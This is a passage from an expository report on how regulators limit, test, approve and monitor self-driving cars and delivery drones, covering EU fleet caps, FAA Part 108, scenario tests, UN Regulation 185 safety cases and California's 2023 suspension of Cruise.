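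The cap limits a fleet's growth more than its size, because a manufacturer may register another 1,500 cars of the same type the next year, and more of a different type. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected in *Small Series Limitation for Automated Vehicles* that the cap would hamper innovation and make it harder to gather experience. The point about experience is only partly convincing. A manufacturer that registered 1,500 cars every January would reach 30 million hours of driving in just under three years, enough to support the EU's figure if nobody died. The financial objection is stronger, since few companies could recover the cost of developing a self-driving car from sales of 1,500 a year.

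Officials meant the cap to be temporary. Connected Automated Driving reported in 2022 that they would review it after two years, and the European Commission planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024. The rules came in March 2026 and covered only valet parking. The implementing regulation of 3 March set the technical requirements, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 23 March (2026) added valet parking to the features that manufacturers may sell in unlimited numbers. Neither act lifted the cap for robotaxis or driverless shuttles. Starting with car parks makes sense because cars move slowly there and are less likely to kill anyone if the safety estimates prove wrong.

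In the United States, the FAA proposes to use numbers differently in Part 108, its planned rule for drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight. The rule would authorise lower-risk operations through permits and all others through certificates. The permit limits below come from a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). The population categories run from 1, for remote areas, to 5, for the centres of big cities.

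| Operation | Maximum weight | Active drones | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb (25 kg) | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb (50 kg) | 25 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | 110 lb (50 kg) | 50 | 2 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 lb (600 kg) | 10 | 1 |
| Recreation | 55 lb (25 kg) | 1 | 3 |

(Another law firm, Pillsbury, gives the agricultural limit as 25 drones.)

Heavy drones would have to stay over nearly empty land, while light ones could fly over suburbs. A company that wanted to exceed these limits could apply for a certificate, whereas a carmaker that reaches the EU's cap must stop growing. Certification would involve a more thorough review, a training programme and a formal system for managing safety. Supply Chain Dive reports that delivery drones flown under a certificate could weigh up to 110 lb and fly over areas of any population density, but the FAA's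 *BVLOS Fact Sheet* rules out flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts.

One bad software update or careless manager can affect a whole fleet, so larger operators need better organisation. A threshold of 100 drones therefore makes sense, even though the 101st drone is no more dangerous than the 100th. But the limit applies to each operator, not each place, so three companies with permits could fly 300 drones over the same suburb, and the residents' risk would depend on the total.

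The proposal has drawn other objections. DLA Piper (2025) reported in October that drone companies and infrastructure operators had criticised the use of population density as the sole measure of risk. Density is a reasonable guide to danger on the ground, but it does not measure how many aircraft are nearby, which SORA assesses separately. Other commenters thought the requirements suited large companies better than small operators and public safety agencies. Commenters also said that because staff would give the drones high-level commands instead of flying them directly, the proposal would remove human intervention as a last safeguard.

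The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and has not yet issued the final rule. An executive order had set a deadline of 2 April 2026, according to DLA Piper. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule had been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July, and that the deadline set by law was 7 December. In the meantime, delivery companies operate under Part 135, an existing set of rules for air carriers, as the FAA has confirmed.

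### Widening a domain in steps

An invented example shows how a company might earn a larger domain. Suppose it runs 100 robotaxis in one city, and the regulator allows them to drive only on dry roads and to have at most one injury crash per million miles. At 25 miles an hour for ten hours a day, the cars cover about 9.1 million miles in the first year and have four injury crashes. A fleet that averaged one injury crash per million miles would have four or fewer over that distance only about 5% of the time, so the regulator can be fairly confident that the cars are safe enough on dry roads.

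The company then asks for permission to drive in rain. Its record on dry roads is weak evidence that the cars will be safe, because wet roads lengthen braking distances and raindrops interfere with cameras and laser sensors. So the company first tests the cars in rain with safety drivers on board, and the regulator then allows them to carry passengers in rain at reduced speed.

In the second year, the fleet has four injury crashes in 8.2 million miles on dry roads and three in 0.9 million miles in rain. Its overall rate of 0.77 crashes per million miles is within the limit, but its rate in rain is 3.3, more than three times the limit. The regulator has to count crashes and miles in the new conditions separately, or the good record on dry roads will hide the higher risk in rain.

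Three crashes could still be bad luck, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have three or more in that many wet miles about 6% of the time. With 500 cars, the regulator would have data from 4.6 million wet miles and could easily distinguish the four or five crashes expected at the limit from the 15 expected at the higher rate. Capping the number of cars therefore protects the public but slows the collection of evidence about each new condition. One compromise is to allow driving in light rain for another year but not in heavy rain.

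If the company next adds night driving, the regulator should not assume that separate approvals for rain and darkness cover a rainy night. Headlights reflect off wet roads, and pedestrians in dark clothes are harder to detect. Because conditions interact, a domain with many of them also needs evidence about their combinations. The EU's valet parking rules handle planned changes to the domain more simply, by requiring the manufacturer to include a process for assessing them in the operating manual.

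### Limits the machine cannot detect

A limit is of little use if the machine finds out too late that it has crossed it. Fog is the standard example. A car can stop within the distance it can see only if

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d,

where v is its speed, t its reaction time, a its braking and d the visibility. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs 181 metres to stop from 130 km/h and 43 metres from 60 km/h. If it enters a fog bank at 130 km/h and visibility drops to 50 metres, it has left its domain and can no longer stop for a stationary lorry ahead. At 60 km/h it would have been all right.

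The EU regulation requires a car to anticipate leaving its domain. Weather reports or warnings from cars ahead can help, but they will sometimes fail, so the car must be able to drive competently outside its domain for at least long enough to slow down and stop. The manufacturer must therefore test it outside its domain too.

JARUS takes a similar view of drones. At every SAIL, the operator must define measurable weather limits and stay within them. From SAIL III upwards, the drone must also be designed to withstand bad weather, so that a wrong forecast alone does not bring it down.

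Some limits are harder for a car to detect than fog because they are limits of its own sensors. Under the valet parking rules, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user the car can detect and react to. If the manufacturer specified a standing child, the car might not detect a toddler lying on the ramp, and it would have no way to detect that it had reached a limit. Only the approval authority can prevent this, by rejecting a specified object that is too large.

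Drones have the same difficulty with people and aircraft they cannot detect. JARUS wants operators to check for scheduled outdoor gatherings, but this would miss a crowd that forms unexpectedly. Under Part 108, drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Crewed aircraft that do not would have to give way to drones, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Their pilots may find it very hard to see a small drone in time. The FAA reopened the question for comments in January 2026, and Ryan notes that the US Government Accountability Office has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding such collisions.

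### Limits too narrow to be useful

A manufacturer can make almost any machine safe enough by severely restricting its use. The first version of UN Regulation 157 allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h, without lane changes, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In practice, this limited the system to motorway traffic jams. Governments later raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

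Several mild limits can also add up to a severe one. If a car has five limits and each independently rules out 10% of trips, the car can complete only 59% of trips. The owner still has to be able to drive, and a blind person who hoped to travel alone still can't rely on the car.

A narrow domain also weakens the safety argument for early approval, which is that the car would replace dangerous human driving. Motorways in dry weather are among the safest places for people to drive, so a car that works only there prevents few deaths even if it never crashes. Comparing it with human drivers on all roads would make it look far better than it is.

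Vehicle rules generally let the manufacturer choose the size of the operating domain, and customers decide whether a small one is worth paying for. This is reasonable as long as customers know what they are buying, but "approved for automated driving" could describe a car that can cross a city at night or one that can only park itself in a particular garage.

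## Testing against defined scenarios

A scenario test puts a machine in a defined situation and checks whether it meets a stated pass condition. Operating limits restrict where a self-driving car may drive, and scenario tests check how it behaves there, for example when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Regulators can use these tests before a car carries any passengers.

### From "safe enough" to a pass condition

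The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles forbids unreasonable risk, which no inspector can measure on a test track. The European Commission therefore listed situations that a car is likely to encounter and attached a requirement to each. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. An inspector can test this with a dummy on a moving platform.

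Some of the conditions permit harm. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car only has to slow down by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h could hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h and still pass. The pedestrian is much more likely to survive at the lower speed, and a car would have to pass every parked van very slowly to always be able to stop for someone hidden behind it.

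A car could pass the collision tests by braking hard when it doesn't need to, so other conditions guard against too much caution. The car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The tests also check that it doesn't obstruct traffic by stopping too often.

The manufacturer must also show that the car is no riskier than a human-driven vehicle, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A car that is worse than people at noticing cyclists can't make up for it by keeping a better distance on motorways. This requirement partly answers the objection that a good average can hide a danger to one group.

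### Where the scenarios come from

The EU regulation divides scenarios into three classes.

| Class | Situation | Example | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ordinary traffic with no immediate danger | The car in front slows for a junction | Drive normally |
| Critical | Rare or difficult conditions that call for emergency action | Another car cuts in close ahead, or low sun blinds the cameras | Avoid a collision or reduce the harm |
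| Failure | Part of the car or its driving system breaks down | A sensor loses its connection | Carry on if it is safe to, or stop in a safe place |

Inspectors have to cause the failures they test for. In tests of automated valet parking, they cover a sensor or cut the wireless connection while the car is moving.

Manufacturers can find scenarios in data or have experts work them out. To find them in data, engineers search crash records and traffic recordings, which provide realistic speeds and distances and some idea of how often each situation occurs. But most of the records describe human drivers, who may not make the same mistakes as a machine.

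Experts start from the car's design and the roads it will use. They list the objects the car could meet, what each might do and how the car should respond, or they work through what would happen if each component failed. They may think of cases that no database contains, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights, but they can only guess how often a car will meet one. Under the regulation, manufacturers can use both methods and should not limit critical scenarios to values already found in databases.

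A scenario such as "another car cuts in" becomes a test only when someone chooses quantities such as the speeds, the gap, the light and the road surface. With ten such quantities and five possible values for each, there are about 9.8 million combinations. If each test takes ten minutes, running them all on a single test track would take 186 years.

Somebody therefore has to decide which combinations matter. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's research centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) advise manufacturers to consider every "reasonably foreseeable" situation in the safety analysis, but not necessarily to test each one. Their example of an extremely unlikely situation is a car that suddenly cuts in and then brakes fully on a clear, fast road. The manufacturer first judges what is foreseeable, and the approval authority checks that judgement.

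### A simulated careful driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prohibits automated lane keeping systems from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated competent and careful driver would have avoided it.

The regulation applies this idea to three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, or the vehicle in front changes lane and reveals an obstacle. It offers two models of the driver as guidance. In the first, the driver can only brake, and responds to a cut-in as follows:

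1. The driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. Braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach full strength, which is 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

If the other car is travelling 20 km/h more slowly, the gap closes by 6.4 metres before the driver starts to brake and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The collision was therefore preventable if the gap was 12 metres when the other car began to leave its lane, but not if it was 8 metres. An automated car may react faster than this driver, and the regulation still requires it to avoid any collision that it safely can.

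In the second model, the driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. The model calculates two danger ratings, each running from 0, when the gap is comfortable, to 1, when even the hardest braking would barely be enough. The "proactive" rating allows for the possibility that the other car will brake hard, while the "critical" rating considers only how the two cars are moving now. If only the proactive rating is above zero, the driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared times that rating, so a rating of 0.5 leads to gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared. Once the critical rating is above zero, the driver brakes at 4 plus twice the critical rating, so a rating of 0.5 leads to hard braking at 5 metres per second squared.

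A driver who slows down early can avoid some crashes that a driver who brakes late can't, so the choice of driver model may determine whether an automated car has to avoid a given crash.

It is also unclear how well either model represents a careful driver. Researchers simulated both in 38 near-crashes in which a car cut in and the real driver avoided a collision. One model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three cases. A regulator using that model would class those three crashes as unpreventable, even though real drivers prevented them. The comparison somewhat favours the drivers, because the sample left out those who crashed. Still, a standard named after a careful driver should not class crashes that ordinary drivers avoid as unpreventable.

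### The EU formula for cut-ins

The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles uses a formula for cut-ins instead of a simulated driver. It is based on the time to collision, the same measure that developers use for near misses. The automated vehicle must avoid the collision if, when the other vehicle is 30 cm into its lane, the time to collision is above

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the automated vehicle's braking, ρ the time it needs to start braking and τ the time its brakes take to reach full strength.

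The formula adds up distances. Before braking starts, the gap shrinks by v × ρ. While the brakes build up, they work at half strength on average, which adds about as much distance as waiting for half the build-up time, or v × τ/2. Braking at full strength until the closing speed reaches zero adds another v²/(2β). Dividing the total distance by v gives a time.

The European Commission assumes that an ordinary vehicle needs 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach its full braking of 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the threshold is

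16.7 / 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds.

If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, the formula assumes braking of only 2.4 metres per second squared, which takes 0.12 seconds to build up. The threshold is then

16.7 / 4.8 + 0.1 + 0.06 = 3.63 seconds.

UN Regulation 157 has nearly the same formula for lane keeping, but with 0.35 seconds in place of the last two terms. The table compares the three thresholds and the gap each represents.

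| Closing speed | EU, ordinary vehicle | UN Regulation 157 | EU, standing passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (4.0 m) | 0.81 s (4.5 m) | 1.32 s (7.3 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s (13 m) | 1.28 s (14 m) | 2.47 s (27 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27 m) | 1.74 s (29 m) | 3.63 s (61 m) |

The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. In a closer cut-in, the automated vehicle may try only to reduce the harm instead of avoiding the collision, but the manufacturer must show that this is safer for everyone involved.

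The difference between the EU's two thresholds reflects a trade-off between usefulness and risk. If another car cuts in 40 metres ahead at a closing speed of 60 km/h, an ordinary vehicle must avoid it, but a shuttle with standing passengers need not. If the Commission had held both to the same threshold, operators would have had to give every passenger a seat and a belt, and so carry fewer people, or let standing passengers fall over when the shuttle braked.

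Whether the trade is a good one depends on how often hard braking is necessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that braking at 6 metres per second squared injures one standing passenger on average, and that nine out of ten of these cut-ins would end harmlessly with gentle braking because the other driver speeds up. Hard braking would then injure ten passengers for every collision it prevented, so gentle braking would be better unless the collisions were very serious.

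For pedestrians and cyclists, the formula assumes braking of 6 metres per second squared even when passengers are standing. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, this reduces the threshold from 1.90 seconds to 0.85, so the shuttle has to brake hard for a cyclist where it could brake gently for a car. This is sensible because a cyclist may die in a collision that would only dent a car, and the regulation forbids manufacturers from prioritising the lives of people inside the vehicle over those outside.

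The thresholds apply in all weather, which limits how useful a vehicle can be in winter. Suppose an ordinary car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on snow. Even if it starts to brake as soon as the other car's movement is visible, 0.72 seconds before the cut-in, it meets the requirement only at closing speeds up to about 31 km/h. The manufacturer would have to make the car drive more slowly on snow or exclude snow from its operational design domain.

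### Combining simulation with real tests

A simulator can run millions of combinations, including ones that would kill someone on a real road, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the car and the road. On a track, testers use the real car and can repeat the same cut-in with soft dummy vehicles. On public roads, the car encounters real people, but testers can't arrange for them to do something dangerous.

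The EU regulation requires physical tests on both a track and the road. Inspectors check lane keeping, cut-ins and obstacles on the track, and junctions, roundabouts and traffic signs on the road. Simulation can supplement these tests but not replace them.

Manufacturers run most of the tests. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a later addendum to the guidance, explains that the authority agrees the test values and chooses which tests to witness or conduct. It must conduct some physical tests but can decide how many. The manufacturer must provide evidence that the car obeys the traffic rules of every EU country where it will drive, but the authority doesn't have to test it in each one.

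The authority must also decide how far to trust the simulator. The European Commission lists five properties to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the car and roads in question. The manufacturer first checks the program for errors and identifies which inputs affect the results most. It then runs the same scenarios in the simulator and in reality, and compares results such as when the brakes came on. Finally, it estimates the remaining uncertainty and adds a safety margin.

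Suppose a manufacturer repeats 30 track tests in its simulator. The simulated car stops 0.2 metres further from the obstacle than the real one on average, and 0.7 metres further in the worst case. The manufacturer might then count a simulated run as a pass only if the car stops with at least 0.7 metres to spare. But if all 30 tests were on dry roads, the manufacturer would learn little about the simulator's accuracy on snow. The regulation therefore allows a simulator to be used only for conditions in which the manufacturer has shown it to be credible.

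Other road users are harder to simulate than brakes. A manufacturer can replay a recording of real traffic, but the recorded drivers won't react to the simulated car. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the driver behind may run into it. The manufacturer can instead simulate drivers who react, but the result then depends on a model of how people drive, which could be wrong in the same way as the models of a careful driver.

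### Situations nobody thought of

A self-driving car can pass every test and still be dangerous in a situation the tests didn't cover. This can happen even when nothing in the car breaks. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

Engineers treat hazards that arise without a fault as a separate problem, with its own international standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The developer should make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for the unknown ones, until the remaining risk from both is acceptably low. The EU requires assessors of automated vehicles to be competent in both this standard and ISO 26262, which deals with faults.

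A scenario can be as unusual as the Cruise crash in San Francisco, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after another car had thrown them into its path.

Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, but it is possible to estimate how often a fleet will meet a new one. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it during their wartime work on codes. If a fleet has driven T hours and has met n kinds of unusual situation exactly once, it will go on meeting new kinds at a rate of about

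n / T per hour.

Suppose a fleet has driven a million hours and has met 20 kinds of situation exactly once. It should then meet a new kind about every 50,000 hours. If one in 200 of these new situations killed someone, they alone would cause one death per ten million hours, which equals the EU's entire indicative limit. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide situations into kinds, and it holds only while the fleet drives on similar roads. A regulator could still use it to challenge a claim that the list of scenarios is complete.

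### Building to the test

A manufacturer that knows the list of tests can design its car to pass them without making it much safer in general. For instance, engineers could tune the software to recognise a standard dummy crossing at 5 km/h, and the car might still miss a man carrying a ladder. The software could even detect that the car is being tested and change how it behaves, as it did in Volkswagen's diesel cars during emissions tests.

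Regulators can make this harder by varying the tests, because a manufacturer that prepares for everything the inspectors might choose has to make a better car. The EU regulation lists the types of scenario, but the authority chooses the combinations of speed, target, position and bend, and it can add scenarios of its own. In the valet parking tests, the European Commission also lets the authority set the pass criteria. Inspectors place the smallest object the car should detect in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just past the foot of a ramp. They also put hard-to-detect objects, such as ones with little contrast to the background, at random places in its path.

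Spot checks are good at finding common weaknesses and poor at finding rare ones. If a car fails in a share f of all combinations, the chance that n randomly chosen tests will include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 60 tests, an authority has a 95% chance of catching a car that fails in 5% of combinations, but only a 6% chance of catching one that fails in 0.1%. Inspectors can improve these odds by choosing combinations near the limit of what the car can do. They also compare each result with the manufacturer's description of how the car should behave. If a car passes but brakes at an unexpected moment, they have reason to investigate, because the manufacturer may not understand its own system.

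Regulators depend on data from cars in use to find types of situations that nobody has thought of, because varied values and spot checks will not reveal them. EU manufacturers must report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios every year, and within a month if they have had to modify the car to remove an unreasonable risk. Authorities can then add the scenario to later tests, but by then a car may already have encountered it on a public road.

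## Safety cases, monitoring in service and withdrawal of permission

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. Regulators of self-driving cars are now adopting the idea because no list of test scenarios covers everything a car will encounter and manufacturers keep changing the software after the tests. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes one-time approval as poorly suited to cars that receive continual updates.

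The argument in a safety case may turn out to be wrong, so regulators combine safety cases with in-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of safety data once a system is in use. They also try to keep the power to restrict or withdraw permission.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already supplements its tests with documents from the manufacturer, because the systems are so complex. UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which the UN's vehicle forum approved on 24 June 2026, go further. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that both rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

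The instruments apply to systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including Level 3 systems. These systems must again drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an account by the American law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity", but manufacturers have four other main duties.

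| Requirement | What the manufacturer does | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Assigns responsibility for safety, trains staff, manages risks and oversees suppliers, from development to use on the road | Audits the organisation |
| Credible tests | Combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and shows how far the simulator can be trusted | Assesses the tools and test sites |
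| Safety case | Argues from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Reviews the argument and may run its own tests |
| In-service monitoring | Reports serious events quickly and wider trends periodically | Uses the reports to check the safety case |
| Data recording | Stores safety data, such as when the system was switched on or off, and protects them from tampering | Retrieves the data when it needs them |

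The safety management system covers how the company handles safety problems, while the safety case explains why the vehicle is safe. If an engineer discovers that a camera fogs up on cold mornings, the management system should ensure that someone who can delay the launch hears about it. The manufacturer should then either explain in the safety case why the car is safe despite the fogging or change the car. A company can pass an audit of its procedures and still build a dangerous car.

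Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object. The United Nations (2026) formally notified them on 30 July, and they have six months from that date to object. UN News was too optimistic when it reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation has no objection period. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the forum's vote is enough to establish it, but it has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

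Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes who is likely to use each of the two instruments: Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, and the global technical regulation, under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. China is basing a national rule on the draft, with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the text into law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with chapters on safety cases and monitoring. The comment period will end in July 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

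### The form of a safety case

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its robotaxi is safe around cyclists after dark. One part of its safety case might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car poses no unreasonable risk to cyclists at night on city streets, at up to 50 km/h. |
| Argument | The car can stop from 50 km/h in 23 metres. If it detects cyclists at least 40 metres away, it can stop for one in its path. |
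| Evidence | In 300 track tests at night, the car detected a dummy cyclist at more than 40 metres every time. |
| Rebuttal | Every dummy had a rear light, and the track was always dry. |
| Reply | The car also passes 300 tests with unlit dummies. The manufacturer limits it to 30 km/h on wet roads at night. |

The stopping distance is based on an assumed reaction time of half a second and assumed braking of 6 metres per second squared. Someone reading a list of 600 passed tests might not notice that none took place in the rain. Writing out the argument makes the gap easier to find, and here it leads the manufacturer to make a narrower claim.

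A good reviewer would also point out that, by the rule of three, 300 successes with no misses show with 95% confidence only that the car misses fewer than 1% of lit cyclists on a dry track. A fleet that passes 10,000 cyclists a night could still miss up to 100 of them. The manufacturer might cite two million recorded night-time encounters on public roads in which its cars never detected a cyclist late. Those records would leave out any cyclist a car failed to detect at all, so someone would have to search a sample of the raw video for missed cyclists.

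The best-known standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It lists the subjects a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover, including road users, sensors, software updates, maintenance and the company's safety culture, but it sets no performance thresholds for the car. The standard is voluntary in the United States, although Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that following the industry's own standards was "the only viable way to get safety". Koopman was the main author of UL 4600, so he was partly recommending his own work.

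UL 4600 also asks for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case is false. For the robotaxi, one could be the share of cyclists it first detects at less than 40 metres. If that share rises above the level assumed in the safety case, the claim no longer holds, even if the car hasn't hit anyone. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) similarly argues for early warning when a car starts to respond differently from the version that passed the approval tests, for example after an update.

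Good indicators are hard to find. The European Commission tested several on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for comparing fleets or software versions, but it would be a poor alarm for single events, because crashes are so rare compared with normal driving that most alarms would be false.

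### Who checks the manufacturer's argument?

The main criticism of safety cases is that the manufacturer chooses what to prove and how much evidence is enough, and the authority may lack the skill to challenge those choices. The UN's draft guidance lends this some support because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, it lets manufacturers explain how they apply the careful-driver standard and does not presume that any one approach is better.

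NHTSA invited comments on the draft global technical regulation in early 2026. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supported safety cases but warned that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It asked for objective criteria and assessment by NHTSA or independent experts. It also wanted manufacturers to keep meeting the ordinary federal safety standards, so that they could not use a broad argument about overall safety to excuse a specific failing.

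The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the American market, agreed that nobody can yet measure the careful-driver standard, and wrote that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft. But it concluded the opposite, that NHTSA should not review safety cases before deployment. The agency has no legal power to do so, and the Alliance feared that long reviews would delay cars that could save lives. It preferred audits of documents, with NHTSA concentrating on monitoring and enforcement once cars are in use.

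The Alliance's members benefit from lighter review, but their point about capacity is plausible. It is less clear that this point supports their conclusion. An agency without the staff to judge a safety case before launch will not judge it any better in an audit a year later. By then it will have crash data, which officials can interpret without understanding the software. But relying on these data exposes the public to risk while the evidence accumulates, which is acceptable for a small fleet and much less so for a large one.

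Outside experts could make up for the lack of expertise in government. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run state licensing agencies, asked for third-party review and public summaries of safety cases (AAMVA, 2026). The Alliance raised fair questions, such as who is liable if a reviewer approves a car that turns out to be dangerous, and whether there are enough qualified reviewers. It also wanted manufacturers to be allowed to use their own staff as reviewers, provided they are separate from the development team. These reviewers know the system best, but they work for the same company as the developers they review.

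Even outside review of a safety case can fail. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the companies had missed serious fire hazards, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record must be safe.

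Supporters of the UN approach can reply that fixed tests have the same weakness. Officials also have to understand the technology to write a test, and a manufacturer can build a car to pass it. Under the UN rules, the authority can also run its own tests if it doubts the argument. Regulation 185 requires approval authorities to be competent. But according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), when Switzerland asked whether this applied to countries that merely accept another's approval, the British representative replied that it applied only to those that grant one. A manufacturer could therefore apply to the least demanding competent authority, and the others would normally have to recognise the result. The same is true of vehicle approvals generally, but it matters more when approval depends on an official's judgement of an argument than when it depends on a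 measured braking distance.

Regulation 185 should enter into force before the guidance that is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently is ready. That guidance is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In October 2026 Britain listed more than 20 flaws in the approved text, including an undefined "area of operation" and a logically inconsistent definition of a critical occurrence, the type of event that manufacturers must report most urgently.

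A detailed safety argument is also difficult to make for some cars. In an "end-to-end" system, a single AI model turns camera images into steering and braking, so there may be no separate cyclist detector for the safety case to describe. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan told the drafting group in October that it may be hard to see how such systems reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Manufacturers of these cars are then back to relying mainly on test results and driving records.

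### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA has no approval to withdraw, so it depends heavily on learning about problems quickly. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, and they report less serious ones monthly.

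Consumer Reports called the order an important step but asked for more detail, including whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether part of the system had failed and whether remote staff were involved. It also asked for the number of miles driven, which is needed to compare companies' crash rates. For example, a company with 10 crashes in 1 million miles would have two and a half times the crash rate of a company with 40 crashes in 10 million miles.

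The Alliance objected that some of the UN's reporting thresholds are too broad. It argued that an injury needing "medical attention" might include one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, and that the need for a tow truck may be a poor sign of severity, since slight damage to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive. The objection about tow trucks seems right. The one about injuries is weaker, because minor injuries are common enough to reveal a change in a fleet's safety long before deaths do, provided the reports distinguish them from serious ones. The Alliance would prefer the UN thresholds to match NHTSA's order, which would at least spare companies from reporting the same crash in two ways.

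### California's suspension of Cruise

American states decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and some issue permits that they can withdraw. California expanded Cruise's permission to operate and then suspended it within three months. On 10 August 2023 the state's utilities commission allowed the company to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. On 2 October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a crash, and on 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits with immediate effect.

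The DMV said it had acted mainly because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its early crash reports.

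A regulator can often tolerate a fault that the manufacturer reports and corrects. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a crash. But nearly all the evidence about a driverless car comes from its manufacturer, so officials who stop trusting the company have little reason to trust the rest of its safety case, even if the crash statistics look good. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

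The suspension also shows that permission is easiest to withdraw while a fleet is small. San Francisco had at most 150 of the cars on the road at any time, and passengers could take another taxi. If a city had replaced half its buses with robotaxis, a sudden suspension would leave thousands of people without their usual transport, and some would drive themselves instead. Officials would be more reluctant to act, so they also need milder measures than suspension. AAMVA suggests a graduated response, from notifying the manufacturer to temporarily restricting operations.

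### Waymo and stopped school buses

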